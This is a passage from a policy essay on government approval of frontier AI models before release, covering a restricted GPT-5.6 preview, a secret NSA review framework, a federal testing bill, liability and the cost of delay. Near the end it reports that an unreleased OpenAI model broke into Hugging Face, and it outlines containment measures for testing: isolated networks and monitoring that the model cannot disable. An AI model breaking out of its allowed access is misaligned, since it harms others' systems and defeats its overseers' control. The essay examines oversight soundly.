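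OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, but at the government's request it released only a limited preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes a launch to around 20 partners, with the government approving each customer. The general release came on 9 July. OpenAI said at the time that this kind of process shouldn't "become the long-term default".

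The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary "in name only", because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. This is persuasive about the pressure on companies, since OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request but would have risked export controls of its own. But the comparison with licensing is too generous in one respect. A licence applicant can usually find out the requirements, whereas Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what the review's requirements were.

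Secrecy also favours companies that have seen the framework, because smaller companies can't prepare for a test they haven't seen. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), smaller and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the NSA's role in both setting the threshold and deciding which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch its mistakes. The FAA also writes and applies its own rules, but it publishes them and takes comments before applying them, so an engineer who spots an error can point it out. The NSA's dual role would be less worrying if outsiders with security clearance could check its benchmark.

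### A bill for mandatory testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would have the Department of Energy test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, looking for dangers such as loss of control and use as a weapon. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and parameters on request. Those who released a model without complying, even as open source, would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

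The bill makes testing compulsory but doesn't seem to require approval. It bans developers from releasing a model if they don't take part in the programme, but it doesn't set a standard that the model must meet. A company could apparently hand over everything, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. The department would have to propose a permanent system, possibly including licensing, within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

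This order is sensible because compulsory tests would give officials comparable evidence from every large developer before they chose a limit. But officials might find a serious danger before Congress had given anyone the power to act on it. A temporary power to block a release would fill that gap. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if this Congress ends without passing it.

### Whether officials should have the final say

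A public authority has no commercial stake in a release and acts for the people a catastrophe would harm. It can also apply the same limit to every company under its jurisdiction. Refusing approval to all of them would largely answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, at least within one country.

Some developers accept that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. After the export controls, Anthropic said that governments should have this power but should use it through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical evidence.

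Officials face limited consequences for a careless approval. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that people harmed by an aircraft fire couldn't sue the government for certifying the aircraft negligently, because the law protects agencies' decisions about how much to inspect. An official who approves a bad model might face a hearing in Congress, but the agency would probably pay no damages. Developers should therefore remain liable for the harm their models cause, even when the government has approved them.

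**Scarce expertise.** Few people can judge a frontier model, and developers can pay them far more than a government can. An authority without its own experts would end up relying on the company's, as the FAA did with Boeing's 737 MAX. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the NSA's standards, while officials keep the final decision. These centres already do secure work for the government and don't depend on AI developers for money. The authority would still need staff who know enough to question the centres' reports. But an approval system for a handful of developers would need perhaps hundreds of experts, rather than the 10,000 the FAA talked about.

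A review does harm when it delays a good product. Suppose a new diagnostic system saves 20 lives a month if it is sound, but one in ten such systems has a hidden fault that kills 100 people a month and takes a year to discover. Delaying the sound systems for a six-month review would lose an expected 108 lives (0.9 × 20 × 6). If the review caught every fault, it would save an expected 120 (0.1 × 100 × 12), so it would be barely worth having. If it caught only half the faults, it would save an expected 60 and do more harm than good. A two-month review would lose only 36 lives to delay, so it would be worthwhile even if it caught only half the faults.

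The speed and quality of reviews matter as much as the decision to require approval. Officials have a reason to be slow, because the public blames them more for approving a system that causes a disaster than for delaying a beneficial one. A legal deadline would help. A 30-day review for frontier models would be short compared with the years it takes to approve an aircraft. It would delay each release by a month but not necessarily reduce the number of releases, since the company could work on its next model in the meantime. But a month of testing can't rule out rare failures, and the authority would sometimes have to refuse approval because it didn't know enough.

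A president who controls releases could favour political allies and punish critics. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly treats one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and excludes the other. The worry has some basis in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, ongoing since February, over its use of the company's models. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. An appeals court later upheld a parallel designation under a different law.

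Virginia limits this danger by tying the building official's decision to a published code. A frontier authority couldn't copy this completely, because there is no settled code and publishing some of its tests would help attackers. It could still publish its procedures and the kinds of ability it tests for, much as an exam board publishes the syllabus but keeps the questions secret. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. That would be better than the present arrangement, in which the government already has much of this power but is subject to few of these limits.

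US courts might also object on free-speech grounds. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that restricting the release of open models, or access to models through a developer's servers, would be a "prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before it happens. American courts rarely allow such bans. An authority would be more likely to survive a challenge if it judged only dangerous abilities and safeguards, and never the opinions a model expresses.

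Approval before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it. For example, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to share models close to release rather than early ones, so the voluntary review might not have caught that model.

Aviation and medical regulators control tests as well as sales. A prototype aircraft needs an experimental certificate, which can restrict where it flies and who is on board. A company needs the FDA's permission to try a high-risk medical device on patients. For a frontier model, the equivalent would be requiring approval before the developer gives it internet access or lets it work unsupervised on the company's own systems.

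Developers run too many experiments for an official to approve each one. The authority could instead approve the conditions for a series of tests, such as an isolated network, monitoring that the model can't switch off, and a named employee with the power to stop the work. Inspectors would have to visit and try to get out of the network themselves, because the company's written description of it could be wrong.
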